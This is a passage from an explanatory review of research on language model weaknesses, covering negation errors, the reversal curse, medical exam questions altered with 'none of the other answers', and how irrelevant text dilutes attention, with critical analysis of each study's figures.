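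The SQuAD system seems to be the exception, but its training data suggests another explanation. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage can't answer, and the right response to these is to give no answer. Among its training questions, 85% of those containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable. The system could have learned to withhold an answer whenever it met one of these words, which would produce a very low score here without any understanding of negation. (The 2.0 presumably covers only questions that had an answer before the change, since a system that withheld every answer would still get credit for the others.)

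The test can't tell the difference because it checks only whether the old answer has gone. It has no new answer to look for, since a passage may mention dozens of people who weren't the Norse leader. NeQA, a set of 300 negated questions, avoids this problem by offering two options:

> A beagle is not a type of _____?
>
> A. dog
> B. pigeon

Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang built NeQA by adding "not" after "is" in questions from an existing multiple-choice science collection. They submitted it to a contest for tasks at which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest. The negated questions can sound odd, but human answers matched the answer key on 98% of a sample.

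Small models scored about as well as random guessing. Beyond roughly 10²² arithmetic operations in training, many series of models, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and the Anthropic models of the time, fell below chance. Scoring below chance requires having learned the relevant facts, because a model that had not learned that a beagle is a dog would choose the correct answer, "pigeon", half the time instead of consistently choosing "dog".

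McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline to an easier task contained within the intended one. The smallest models can't handle the format and answer at random. Larger models can complete "A beagle is a type of" but don't apply the "not", so their knowledge leads them to the wrong option. If this is right, even larger or better-trained models should do better once they learn to apply the negation, and accuracy plotted against size should form a U.

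One series did recover in this way, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained further on model-written answers that people had rated highly. Google's PaLM improved slightly at its largest size but still did worse than the smallest PaLM. Most of the other series were still getting worse at their largest size. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so NeQA shows how the weakness developed but not how common it is now.

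### Current models and the wording of a negation

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) tested 29 models on simple inferences about what is possible, probable or certain. Most were open models with between 270 million and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a few were leading commercial ones. A typical prompt contains the statement that Savir is probably going to be at a party and the question "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" The right answer is yes, but it changes to no if the question begins "Is it false that".

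The benchmark has 14,320 such prompts. Some conclusions follow from the premise and others don't, and each question comes in several wordings. The table gives the average accuracy of all 29 models.

| Wording | Affirmative | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Is it true / false that" | 71.0% | 58.4% |
| "Is it probable / not probable that" | 71.4% | 56.5% |
| "Is it correct / incorrect that" | 69.9% | 56.0% |
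| "Is it valid / invalid to conclude that" | 67.6% | 48.8% |
| "Does it follow / not follow that" | 67.7% | 29.2% |

Swapping one affirmative wording for another changes accuracy by less than 4 points. Negation lowers accuracy by 13 to 19 points in the first four rows and by 38 in the last. Some of the strongest models lost the most on "Does it not follow that". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemma 4 31B each scored at least 60 points lower on it than on the other negated wordings.

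These three models' scores also fit the formula for a model that ignores "not". On the affirmative and negated "follow" questions combined, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B scored 50% and Opus 4.7 scored 51%. If both versions count equally, each model's accuracy on the affirmative questions and its accuracy on the negated ones add up to about 100%.

A more charitable explanation is that "Does it not follow that he might be there?" can be a rhetorical question. In ordinary English, someone who thinks it does follow would answer "yes", but the answer key requires "no". Hasan and colleagues warn that "not" in such questions is ambiguous and can sound like a request for agreement, so they compared it with clearer wordings. "Is it incorrect that" is harder to hear as a request for agreement than "Is it not correct that".

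Average accuracy was 52.3% when questions used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". The gap was 61 points for Sonnet 4.6, which answered "yes" to 23.5% of questions with the first, clearer wording and 84.5% with the second, ambiguous wording. This change is consistent with the model interpreting the ambiguous questions as requests for agreement. Opus 4.7's share of "yes" answers rose from 10.0% to 66.4%.

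This explanation doesn't account for "Is it not probable that", which also invites agreement but had about the same accuracy as "Is it false that". Hasan and colleagues didn't give the questions to people, whose answers would show how often an ordinary reader says "yes" to each form. Without that comparison, the 60-point drops are weak evidence that strong models can't process negation.

The answer key also treats claims that don't follow from the premise as false, which affects the clearer wordings too. In one prompt, the only premise is that Savir *might* be at the party. It doesn't follow that he probably will be, so the correct answer in the key is "no" for "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" and "yes" when "true" is replaced with "false". But the premise leaves open that Savir is likely to come, so a careful reader could refuse to call the claim false.

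"Is it invalid to conclude that" doesn't have this problem, because it is about the inference, not the fact. Gemma 4 31B scored 100%, after rounding, on the "valid" and "invalid" questions together, compared with 85% on "true" and "false". The 85% is close to what a model would score if it answered everything correctly except that it never called an unsupported conclusion false. At least one current model can therefore apply a negation reliably when the question is precise. On the same "valid" and "invalid" questions, Sonnet 4.6 scored only 88% and Opus 4.7 only 84%.

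Many of the weaker models simply tended to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. DeepSeek-R1 32B's scores, for example, are consistent with saying "yes" to nearly everything. When a conclusion followed from the premise, it scored 95.3% on affirmative questions and 8.7% on negated ones. Ignoring "not" could explain those two scores, but the model also said "yes" to most affirmative questions where the conclusion didn't follow, and scored only 34.9% on them.

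Hasan and colleagues therefore compute accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no", and take the lower of the two. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0 on this measure, and guessing scores 50%. Only 9 of the 29 models exceeded 50%. On the affirmative questions alone, only 10 did, so negation isn't the main cause of the models' habit of favoring one answer.

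For all these scores, the researchers turned off written reasoning where possible and read only the first token of the reply. A model that reasons before it answers might do better.

### How a model can register "not" and still answer wrongly

Adding "not" to a question, like adding an irrelevant sentence, can change a model's scores for the possible answers without changing which one is highest. A wrong answer to a negated question therefore doesn't show that the "not" had no effect. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026; not the group behind MedMisBench) distinguish cases where the "not" has no effect from cases where it changes the scores but not the answer. They wrote 648 pairs of incomplete sentences and tested six small open models on them.

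Take "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Frog" suits the original and "mammal" suits the negated version. Let D be the model's score for "mammal" minus its score for "frog". The two measures are:

- **Accuracy on negated prompts** is the share of negated prompts for which D is above zero, so that "mammal" beats "frog".
- **Sensitivity** is the share of pairs for which D is higher with "not" than without it.

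Suppose that without "not" the model gives "frog" a score of 8 and "mammal" a score of 3, so D is −5. With "not", the scores are 6 and 5, so D is −1. The odds in favour of "frog" fall from about 148:1 to less than 3:1. This pair counts towards sensitivity because "not" shifted the scores in the right direction, but the model still answers "frog".

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity |
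| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

Llama 3.1 answered 50.5% of the negated prompts correctly. It would have answered only about 5% correctly if it had ignored "not". Guessing would also give about 50%, but it wouldn't explain the model's sensitivity of 97.4%, which measures how often "not" shifted the model's scores in the right direction, by any amount. The shift was nearly always in the right direction, but about half the time it was too small to make the answer correct.

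To find out why the shift falls short, Zhou and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These models process text in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier words to the current position, and other components then transform what has arrived there. The researchers describe this route for the negation:

1. In the early layers, attention heads carry information about "not" to the position of the negated word. By layer 4 of Llama's 32 layers, a simple statistical classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal state whether the word was negated.
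2. In the middle layers, around layer 14, attention heads carry a combined meaning to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its next word. For "not a gas", this signal raises the score of "solid".
3. Later components turn this signal into higher scores for suitable answers.

Another route, which Zhou and colleagues call a shortcut, counteracts this one. Some attention heads in the middle and later layers respond to the word "amphibian" and raise the scores of words that usually go with it, such as "frog", regardless of the "not". The final answer depends on which route has the larger effect on the scores.

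Researchers tested the account by disabling attention heads. At the last word of the prompt, the disabled heads could attend only to that word and to a meaningless marker at the start, so they could not bring in information from the rest of the sentence. Disabling heads around layer 14 of Llama sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, as expected if the negation travels through them, while disabling heads around layer 17 raised accuracy.

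When the researchers disabled all attention at that position from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral, with little loss on the original prompts. They picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts they measured the gain on, so the gain on new prompts would probably be smaller. About a third of the answers to negated prompts were still wrong, so the shortcut they removed isn't the only cause of errors.

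A model could reach the right answer by raising the score of "solid" or by lowering the scores of words related to gas. Zhou and colleagues found both effects, and concluded that raising suitable words matters more. They had another language model check the ten words that each layer's attention raised most and the ten it lowered most. It found words related to the negated phrase among those raised in more than 80% of the examples, and words related to the original concept among those lowered in just over 30%. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia".

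The shortcut appears early in training. Zhou and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply near the start, then partly recovered. A model may learn which words go together before it learns when "not" should override those associations.

### Training on negated sentences

Training on more examples in which "not" changes what can sensibly follow might help models that have seen too few. Rezaei and Blanco tried this with BERT and the similar model RoBERTa in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025). They took pairs of neighbouring sentences from Wikipedia and used rules to add a negation to the second sentence or remove one from it.

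For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" is followed by "It didn't display any images", which the rules for reversing meaning change to "It displayed some images". One training task was to predict whether the second sentence was the real continuation. Another was to predict, from the first sentence alone, whether the next would contain a negation. The rules reversed the meaning correctly in 96 of the 100 sentences that the researchers checked by hand.

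Rezaei and Blanco had also tried GPT-4 and Llama 2 for the rewriting, but these models kept making extra changes that preserved the original meaning. They suspect the models were reluctant to write false statements about real things. Anyone who uses a language model to negate test questions should check for the same problem.

The main test was CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions about passages that contain negations. Either task alone raised accuracy by between 1.8 and 9.1 points, depending on the model. A stricter CondaQA measure gives credit only if the model answers a question correctly for the original passage and for three edited versions of it. The task of recognising the real continuation raised the smaller RoBERTa's score on this measure from 2.4% to 17.6%, and the larger one's from 29.6% to 34.0%. Before that, the smaller RoBERTa had answered 48.2% of questions correctly but had rarely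 answered the same question correctly for all four versions of the passage.

Accuracy on three standard tests of inference mostly changed by less than 2 points, so the training usually did little harm elsewhere. But Rezaei and Blanco did considerable damage to the larger RoBERTa when they trained it on both tasks at once. In one test of factual knowledge, it completed negated sentences with the forbidden word in 0.8% of cases, down from 14.3%, but its accuracy on the ordinary versions of such sentences also fell, from 15.5% to 3.7%. A model can avoid completing "A beagle is not a" with "dog" because it has lost the link between beagles and dogs, and Rezaei and Blanco point out that random answers would also pass the negated test.

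BERT and RoBERTa are much smaller than current assistants and work differently, so these gains may not carry over. Rezaei and Blanco chose them partly because small models are cheaper to run.

### Negative questions in medical exams

None of these experiments used medical exam questions. They show that models make negation errors, but they don't give an error rate for medicine. Wording also affected the results in the tests by Hasan and colleagues too much to assume that one rate fits every kind of negative question.

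Medical questions can be negated or reversed in several ways. "Which of the following is not a cause" uses the separate word "not", which Zhou and colleagues studied. "Contraindicated", meaning that a patient should not receive a treatment, has the negation built into the word, as "invalid" does. It is also a common medical term, so a model may have learned directly which drugs it applies to and not need to reverse the question. "Least likely" reverses a ranking without using a negation. A model could handle one of these forms correctly and get another wrong.

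An overall exam score could hide the problem. Suppose that 5 of 100 questions end in "except" and a model gets 90% of the ordinary ones right. If it ignored every "except", it would choose an option that fits the description each time and get all five wrong. Its total would be 85.5%, still a strong result. In practice, an assistant that made the same mistake could recommend a drug that the patient must avoid.

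A fair medical test would pair each negative question with a positive one and report the two scores separately. For example, it could describe a patient and name two drugs, one safe and one contraindicated. One version would ask which drug is suitable, and the other would ask which is not. A doctor would need to confirm that exactly one drug fits each version. Replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers" measures something different, because the question stays positive.

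### Asking for a fact from its other end

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that give B and ask for A. They invented people and descriptions, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", so that the facts couldn't already be in any model's training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on 30 rewordings of each fact, then asked for the description given the name and for the name given the description.

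When the training sentences gave the description first, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences gave the name first, it produced the right description from the name 50.0% of the time and the right name from the description 0% of the time. In this last test, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the set.

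The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. When they asked it to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it was right 79% of the time. When they then gave it those parents and asked for the child, it was right 33% of the time. Their best-known example is Tom Cruise and his mother.

The celebrity test is harder to interpret than the fine-tuning experiment with invented facts, because web pages mention Tom Cruise far more often than they mention his mother, a parent may have several children, and a developer may have trained a model not to discuss private individuals. The fine-tuning experiment avoids these problems because the researchers controlled everything the model learned about each person.

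The likely cause lies in how models learn. Training on "A's mother is B" raises the probability of B after a text about A. It doesn't directly train the probability of A after a text about B. In probability theory the two are linked by Bayes' rule,

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. But nothing in the training forces the network to keep its predictions consistent with this rule. It can learn to go from A to B without changing what it predicts when a text starts with B.

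The reversal curse affects facts that a model has to recall from training. If the prompt states that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, a capable model can name her son. With negation errors, by contrast, the model may be able to recall the relevant fact and still choose the wrong option.

Later work supports this explanation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) estimated how much individual training texts affect a model's output. Texts had a strong influence when they mentioned two things in the same order as the prompt and its answer, and much less when the order was reversed. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu et al., 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, in some versions keeping names intact. The models became better at reversed questions.

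The direction in which a fact is stated could matter in medicine because a textbook entry usually starts with a disease and lists its findings, while a vignette gives the findings and asks for the disease. For common diseases, the training data will also include many case reports and exam questions that go from findings to diagnosis. A rare disease that appears mostly in textbook entries would be a better test of the reversal curse.

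## Questions whose familiar answer has been made wrong

A model trained on thousands of exam questions may recognise a case and repeat its usual answer. Researchers test for this by keeping a question familiar but making that answer wrong. Some remove the correct option, and others add a fact about the patient that rules out the obvious diagnosis. Removing the correct option often lowers accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points, far more than rewording does. Part of that loss comes from the format, because many models rarely choose "none of the other answers" (NOTA), even when they can give the right answer themselves.

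### Taking the correct answer off the list

One question in the NOTA study by Bedi and colleagues is about a three-week-old boy whose left forefoot turns inward. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) prints the vignette in full. The boy's heel is normally positioned, and the foot straightens when someone tickles its outer edge. These signs point to flexible metatarsus adductus, a mild condition that usually goes away without treatment. The correct answer is "Reassurance", and the other options are a brace and two kinds of foot surgery.

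In the altered version, "None of the other answers" replaces "Reassurance". A doctor who would have reassured the parents still has no reason to choose surgery or a brace meant for clubfoot, so the new option is correct.

Bedi and colleagues made this swap in 100 MedQA questions, and a clinician confirmed that NOTA was correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, writing out a chain of thought each time.

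| Model | Original | With NOTA | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the fewest points. The order of the next three is less certain because the paper's text and table disagree. The text gives losses of 33.8 points for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* uses the table's figures, while Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, uses the text's. The table is more likely to be right, since each loss in it matches the difference between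 the two scores beside it.

With only 68 questions, the estimated losses are imprecise, but most are too large to be explained by chance. DeepSeek-R1's net loss of six correct answers is borderline. It is just significant if six answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, but if seven went from right to wrong and one went the other way, the exact probability is 0.07. The published confidence intervals don't resolve this, because they seem to come from a different set of 74 questions, since every limit is a multiple of 1/74.

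A much larger test supports the result for one model. Cocchieri and colleagues made the same kind of swap in 1,259 MedQA questions, and the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 83.1% to 41.7%, almost the same as in the smaller study. They do not report that a clinician checked the altered questions, so some of the new answer keys may be wrong.

### Reluctance to choose NOTA

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model should keep its score if it reasons through a case, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. But the task has changed from recognising one good option to rejecting all the others. A model may work out that the boy's foot needs no treatment and still pick the brace, because it chooses as if one of the listed treatments must be right.

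Cocchieri and colleagues also asked the MedQA questions without any answer options, which helps to separate the two explanations. If a model can still give the right answer, it doesn't depend on seeing the familiar phrase among the options.

| Model | Original options | No options | NOTA | NOTA, question hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 90.1% | 72.4% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.8% | 89.6% | 73.0% | 14.5% |
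| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 88.5% | 58.1% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 83.1% | 41.7% | not tested |
| MedGemma 4B | 65.7% | 73.0% | 4.7% | not tested |

Llama 3.3 70B answered 83.1% of the questions correctly without options, but only half as many when the correct option was "none of the above" (NOTA). MedGemma 4B scored 4.7% with NOTA. Random guessing would give 25%, so ignorance alone can't explain the score, and the model must have been avoiding the option.

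The scores without options may be somewhat too high, because another language model matched each free answer to the nearest original option, which could give credit to a vague reply. That may be why MedGemma appears to do better without options than with them.

In the last column, the models saw only the four options and had to guess. They chose NOTA far less often than the 25% expected from random choice. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it told the models that they had trained on the dataset and should recall the answer, and NOTA was not in the original dataset.

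When given only the original options, without the question, the same three models still got 39% to 44% of the MedQA answers right. For the question about the boy's foot, GPT-5-mini worked out from the treatments that the question was probably about metatarsus adductus or clubfoot, and correctly chose "Reassurance". The correct option can therefore be a clue, so replacing it with NOTA removes that clue as well as requiring an unusual choice.

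A tester could measure how much the reluctance matters by replacing a wrong option, rather than the correct one, with NOTA and counting how often a model chooses it by mistake. Bedi and colleagues don't report such a control. On the altered questions alone, a program that always chose NOTA would score 100%.

### Four changes to Polish medical exams

MediPhi, a small medical model, did better on Polish exam questions when they were changed to make NOTA the correct answer. It scored about 60% on the changed questions, compared with 30% to 42% on the originals. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a bias towards NOTA. On English versions of two of the exams, MediPhi's accuracy fell when NOTA was correct, as the other models' did.

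Lasik and colleagues tested 21 models on a collection of 38,431 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. Each question has five options. The researchers altered 68% of the questions, using one of four changes:

- **Multiple statements.** The original question lists numbered statements about chemotherapy, for example, and offers combinations such as "1,2" or "all of the above". The altered version removes the combinations, and the model has to list every true statement.
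- **Multiple answers.** The original asks what six-month-old infants typically do, and two of its options are "answers A and B are correct" and "answers A, B, and C are correct". The altered version deletes these two, and the model has to select every correct activity.
- **Answer substitution.** NOTA replaces the correct option, as in the study by Bedi and colleagues. In one example, the patient has a direct inguinal hernia, but the list now contains only other kinds of hernia and NOTA.
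- **Open-ended questions.** The options disappear. A woman has heavy periods, fatigue and a mass in the pelvis, and the model has to supply "anaemia, uterine myomas" (benign growths in the womb) in its own words.

Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba, did best on the altered questions, but its accuracy still fell by 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. These figures combine the first three changes but leave out the open-ended questions. The next table gives the model's plain average over the seven sets of exams (five Polish and two English), along with the score expected from random guessing.

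| Change | Original | Altered | Guessing, original | Guessing, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple statements | 73.5% | 48.5% | 20% | 14% with three statements, 3% with five |
| Multiple answers | 76.2% | 48.2% | 20% | 14% with three options |
| Answer substitution | 79.8% | 46.0% | 20% | 20% |

Lower odds of a lucky guess explain only a small part of the first loss. Suppose that the model knows the answer to a share *k* of the original questions and guesses the rest at random. Then

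*k* + (1 − *k*) / 5 = 0.735,

so *k* is 0.669. Even if guessing never succeeded on the altered questions, accuracy would fall only to 66.9%. That accounts for less than 7 of the 25 points. The same calculation for multiple answers gives about 6 of 28 points.

Stricter scoring explains some of the remainder. In the chemotherapy question, statements 1 and 2 are true and 3 is false. A model that knows 1 is true and 3 is false can find the right combination in the original list without judging statement 2. In the altered version, it has to judge all three correctly. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would get 81% on the original (0.9²) and 73% on the altered version (0.9³), although its knowledge is the same. With more statements, the gap can be larger. The published scores don't show how much of the loss is due to stricter scoring and how much to clues in the removed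 combinations.

Answer substitution avoids both problems, since there are still five options and one correct answer, but it produced the largest loss, 34 points. That loss must come from the absence of the original correct option, from reluctance to choose NOTA, or from faulty answer keys. Faulty keys are a serious possibility because a program selected the questions and changed the keys, and Lasik and colleagues describe no medical check of this group. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the clinician removed 32 of 100 questions after checking them. If a similar share of the Polish questions were unsuitable, they could account for much of the loss.

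Faulty keys can't explain why many models scored below chance. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 10% on the NOTA questions, half of what guessing would give. Lasik and colleagues restricted replies to the permitted letters, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning. Llama scored about 42% in the two MedQA tests, where it could, but those questions were also different and had four options.

On the open-ended questions, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1%. Lasik and colleagues don't compare this with its score on the same questions with options, so the figure doesn't show how much removing the options lowered its score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked the answers and was more lenient than the medical experts who checked a sample. It accepted 36% of the sampled answers, while the experts accepted 30%. An unfamiliar format alone can also lower scores. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*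 (2025) reports that performance changed moderately when models had to answer freely and more strongly when they had to give a ranked list of answers. Two of the models in that study had been trained specifically on multiple-choice questions.

### Whether the models had memorised the Polish exams

If the models had seen these questions and answers in training, which researchers call data contamination, their scores on the original questions would be too high, and the altered questions would reveal this. Lasik and colleagues found little evidence of contamination.

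Six models first took a quiz in which they had to pick the original wording of an exam question from among altered copies. Their results gave an estimate of the share of questions each model had already seen. The estimates ranged from about 3% to 27% across the 2015, 2020 and 2026 exams. They were no lower overall for 2026, although those questions were too new to have been in the training data, so the method seems to report some contamination even where there is none.

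The researchers checked this more directly by searching the web for the questions and their answers. For 194 questions from the 2023 final exam for medical graduates, they found 36 pages that contained both a question and its correct answer. They found no such pages for the specialist exam, which is less popular with publishers of revision material. Yet when NOTA replaced the correct option, Qwen3.5-122B lost 35.5 points on the graduate exam and 35.1 on the specialist exam. If memorised answers had caused most of the loss, it should have been larger on the graduate exam.

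Accuracy on the English exams also wasn't clearly lower for recent years, although it should have been if the models had memorised the older exams. These checks can't rule out that the models learned from similar questions elsewhere, since a model can learn to associate a hernia's description with its usual name without having seen that particular exam question.

### Seven versions of the same question

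Average accuracy can hide the fact that a model gets different questions right each time. Cocchieri and colleagues therefore created seven versions of each question and measured whether a model's answers stayed consistent across all of them. The versions are the original, the NOTA version, the open-ended version, one with the correct answer always in position D, one without option letters, one with Roman numerals, and one that asks for the three incorrect options, which is a form of polarity inversion.

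They define two measures:

- **ReAcc** is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in all seven versions.
- **ReCon** is the share of questions for which it gives the same answer in all seven versions, right or wrong. For NOTA and for the version that asks for incorrect options, the researchers convert the reply to the original option it implies.

If a model always chose the brace for the boy's foot, its answers would count towards ReCon but not ReAcc. The table shows results averaged over MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a general collection of exam questions.

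| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, NOTA | ReAcc | ReCon | ReAcc without NOTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 64.1% | 58.0% | 62.8% | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.1% | 63.5% | 54.1% | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 55.2% | 45.6% | 50.7% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4% | 42.0% | 35.8% | 39.8% | 60.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.6% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 24.9% |

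ReAcc can't be higher than a model's accuracy on the hardest version, which was NOTA for every model in the table. GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% on NOTA, and the other six versions together lowered its ReAcc by only 6 more points. ReAcc therefore mostly reflects accuracy on NOTA. Without that version, ReAcc rises by 14 to 25 points but is still well below ordinary accuracy.

Leaving out NOTA also changes the comparison between medical and general models. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that medical training gives no advantage in reliability. Two of the three medical models had a lower ReAcc than the general models they were built on when all seven versions were included, but all three had a higher ReAcc when NOTA was left out. MedGemma 4B, for example, went from 3 points behind its base model to 4 points ahead. The researchers suggest that medical training may teach a model to expect a correct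 answer in the list.

Some of the remaining inconsistency may be random, since Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version once and used the default temperature for reasoning models. Asking the original question seven times would show how much ReCon falls without any edit. However, one purely visual change, replacing the option labels A to D with Roman numerals, lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 10 points, while the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. Since the options were the same, this loss reflects a problem with the labels or with reading the reply, not with medical knowledge.

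### Familiar cues in unfamiliar cases

Instead of removing an answer option, researchers can write the patient's story so that it suggests a familiar but wrong answer. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such questions, called mARC-QA, for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*.

The questions exploit the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps someone from seeing a better one. A person who has just solved several puzzles by pouring water between three jugs, for instance, may use all three again when two would do. Kim and colleagues tried to trigger the same habit in three ways:

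- A familiar cue appears with a fact that cancels it. One patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clotting, which often leads to a brain bleed in exam questions. But this patient has no brain.
- The usual treatment looks plausible, but the story lacks a fact that would justify it. The correct choice is to seek more information, an option that appears in 53 of the 100 questions.
- A test result lies near the usual threshold for treatment, but the patient's circumstances make that threshold inapplicable.

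OpenAI's o1 answered a question about blood pressure and an amputated limb with the usual advice to recheck a doubtful reading. Its answer included the false claim that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead.

The best models scored about 50%: DeepSeek-R1 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%, significantly more than any of the models. The physicians had two hours for the test, or just over a minute per question. Some medical models scored close to zero because their replies were off topic, so their scores aren't evidence of a fixed habit. All the leading models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

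The comparison shows that the questions were harder for these models than for the physicians, but not why. Unlike the NOTA tests, mARC-QA has no ordinary version of each question, so nobody can subtract the errors that a model would have made anyway. To reduce errors from missing knowledge, Kim and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a medical graduate. Models may also avoid "seek more information" for the same reason that they avoid NOTA. Separate scores for questions with and without the "seek more information" option would help to test this.

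Some of the logic is also open to dispute. Kim and colleagues treat a missing brain as ruling out intracranial haemorrhage, but "intracranial" means inside the skull, and blood vessels in the membranes there can also bleed. A test-taker might also doubt that a living patient could have no brain, and assume the question isn't meant literally.

On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians answered incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on those 20 and about 52% (by calculation) on the other 80, so the questions that were hard for physicians were no harder for the model than the rest. Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of the 20 and consistently wrong on eight. They take this as evidence that the questions aren't flawed, since flaws should make the model's answers vary. That argument works for ambiguous questions but not for wrong answer keys, because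 a model that consistently gives the right answer would be marked consistently wrong.

Kim and colleagues also report that the models were overconfident. They asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and used the agreement between the answers as a measure of confidence. They then calculated the Brier score, the average of

(*c* − *y*)²,

where *c* is the confidence, and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that gives the same wrong answer 15 times has a confidence of 1 and gets the maximum penalty of 1. The leading models often repeated wrong answers, and smaller models were even more overconfident.

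This method probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which hides how close in probability the second-best answer was, and a few days' difference in an adult's age is only a weak cue for a model to change its answer.

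## What irrelevant text does inside the model

A fall in accuracy shows that an added sentence changed a model's answers, but not how. With an open model, researchers can read the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and alter some of them to see how the answer changes. They have found that irrelevant text makes its own words more likely to appear in the output and that, separately, support for the right answer often falls. The first effect is well established but rarely decides an answer by itself. The second may explain more of the errors, but the evidence for it comes mostly from one study of small models.

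### How added words take attention

An attention head gathers information from the words so far into one weighted sum. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set out the standard formula. The head computes a score s for each word and converts the scores into weights with softmax, the function that also turns option scores into probabilities. With n words, the weight of word i is

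w_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n)),

and the head's output is

w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n,

where v_i is a list of numbers that holds information from word i. The weights always add up to 1, so an added word can gain weight only if other words lose it.

Suppose an attention head processing the case of the patient who sneezes every April gives "April" a score of 3 and nine other words a score of 0. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, "April" gets 20.1 / (20.1 + 9), or 69% of the weight. Now suppose the text also includes the six words "His sister had influenza last winter".

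| Scores of the six added words | Weight on "April" | Weight on "influenza" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing added | 69% | – |
| All −5 | 69% | 0.02% |
| All 0 | 57% | 3% |
| "influenza" 2, the rest 0 | 48% | 18% |

Researchers call this loss of weight attention dilution. A head can reduce it by giving irrelevant tokens very low scores, but the range of its scores limits how much. Veličković and colleagues prove that if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token can get more than e^δ / n of the weight, where n is the number of tokens. When they fed about 4,000 tokens of computer code to Gemma 2B, a small Google model, δ averaged 5.7 across its heads. At that value, no token could get more than about 7% of the weight. In the sharpest head, δ was 14.8, which is large enough that the formula sets no limit at this length.

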